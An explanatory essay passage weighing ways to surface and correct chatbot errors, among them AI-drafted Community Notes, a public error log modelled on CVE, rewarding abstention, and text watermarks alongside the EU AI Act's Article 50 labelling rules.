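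X began letting AI programs draft Community Notes in July 2025. The programs can respond to posts that no volunteer has got round to, but people still have to rate the drafts. If ratings are already scarce, more drafts may only add to the unpublished notes, much as AI-written submissions add to Wikipedia's review queues. Most of the work therefore still falls to volunteers, even if drafting takes almost no effort.

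Community Notes does well on public visibility, challenge and correction for later readers. Contributors can add notes to AI-written posts on X, including public replies by the chatbot Grok, and other websites could adopt the same method. Contributors can't add a note to a private answer unless the user publishes it. Wikipedia needs this method less because its editors can remove a false sentence instead of attaching a note.

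### A public log of errors

A user who catches a chatbot's mistake could report it to a public log, with the question, the answer, the model's version and evidence that the claim is false. The provider would have to reply and record what it changed. Software companies already use a similar system, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. Since 1999, it has given publicly known security flaws their own identifiers, so that companies and customers can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw.

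A log of reported chatbot errors would help other people find the errors, trace them to a model and add evidence. Researchers could also count how many reports a company had ignored. Someone outside the company should keep the log, because Grokipedia's software changed the labels on its own past decisions. Charlotin's database of invented court citations shows that an outsider can maintain such a log when the errors appear in public documents.

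The work of checking reports would grow quickly with the number of ordinary conversations. If chatbots gave 10 million wrong answers a day and users reported one in a thousand, the log would receive 10,000 reports daily. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take 2,500 hours, which would require more than 300 people working eight-hour days. Grouping similar reports would help, although a model may word the same mistake in many ways. The staff would also have to reject false reports from people who disliked a true answer.

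Publishing a false accusation to correct it could spread it further. The log would need rules like those on Wikipedia's noticeboard for living people, where editors link to a defamatory edit instead of repeating it. Private answers have no public page to link to, so some entries would have to be visible only to the reviewers, the provider and the person concerned.

A log could cover all three cases, but for private answers it depends on the user noticing the mistake. It also doesn't correct anything by itself. Fixing a model's answer is much harder than deleting a sentence from an article, and a new version of the model could bring back an error that the log listed as fixed.

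### Rewarding models that decline to answer

Developers could prevent some of these reports by training and grading models so that a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know". This would reduce errors in private answers, without anyone having to read the conversations, and in text that users later publish or paste into Wikipedia.

Changing a test's scoring takes almost no effort, but the resulting caution means users lose some correct answers. When Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer whenever its two attempts disagreed, it lost about one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided. That is a good tradeoff for questions about drug doses but a poor one for someone trying to remember the name of a film.

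Abstention doesn't improve any of the five conditions. The remaining errors are as private and as hard to correct as before, and they may be more persuasive if users learn that the model usually admits when it is unsure. But if the model makes fewer errors, people have less to police.

### Labels, watermarks and Article 50

Labels and watermarks can help people identify AI text, but they don't show whether it is true. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a program can recognise. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed making one from the choice of words. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret rule to put, say, half of the vocabulary on a "green" list and makes those tokens slightly more likely.

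A detector that knows the rule counts the green tokens. If there are *g* of them in a text of *T* tokens, it calculates

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

Unmarked text should be about half green, giving a *z* near 0. A 200-token passage with 140 green tokens has a *z* of 5.7, and fewer than one in ten million unmarked passages would have a *z* that high by chance. In a 20-token answer with the same proportion of green tokens, *z* is only 1.8, and about 6% of unmarked answers would have a *z* at least that high. A watermark can therefore identify a long article much more reliably than a one-sentence answer.

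Watermarking takes little extra computation and need not make the text noticeably worse. Google DeepMind tested its SynthID watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings, as Dathathri and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024. But rewriting or translating the text can weaken the watermark, and someone running a downloaded model can turn it off, so text without a watermark may still be AI-written.

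Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

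Article 50 also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption gives publishers a reason to provide outside review and take responsibility for mistakes, both of which chatbot answers usually lack. A careless publisher could abuse it by having an employee skim each article, but would still be responsible for the result.

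A label adds little to a private answer, because people who open ChatGPT already know they are using AI. On the open web, it can warn readers who would otherwise assume that a person wrote the page. But an "AI-generated" label also makes people doubt true headlines, and it may make unlabelled falsehoods more believable. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without one.

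A watermark could be more useful to Wikipedia's editors, because it would help them choose which footnotes to check. The source checker's flags are usually right when most citations are bad and usually wrong when few are. A watermark could have led editors to the AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata*, but a person or a program would still have had to read the passage's sources.
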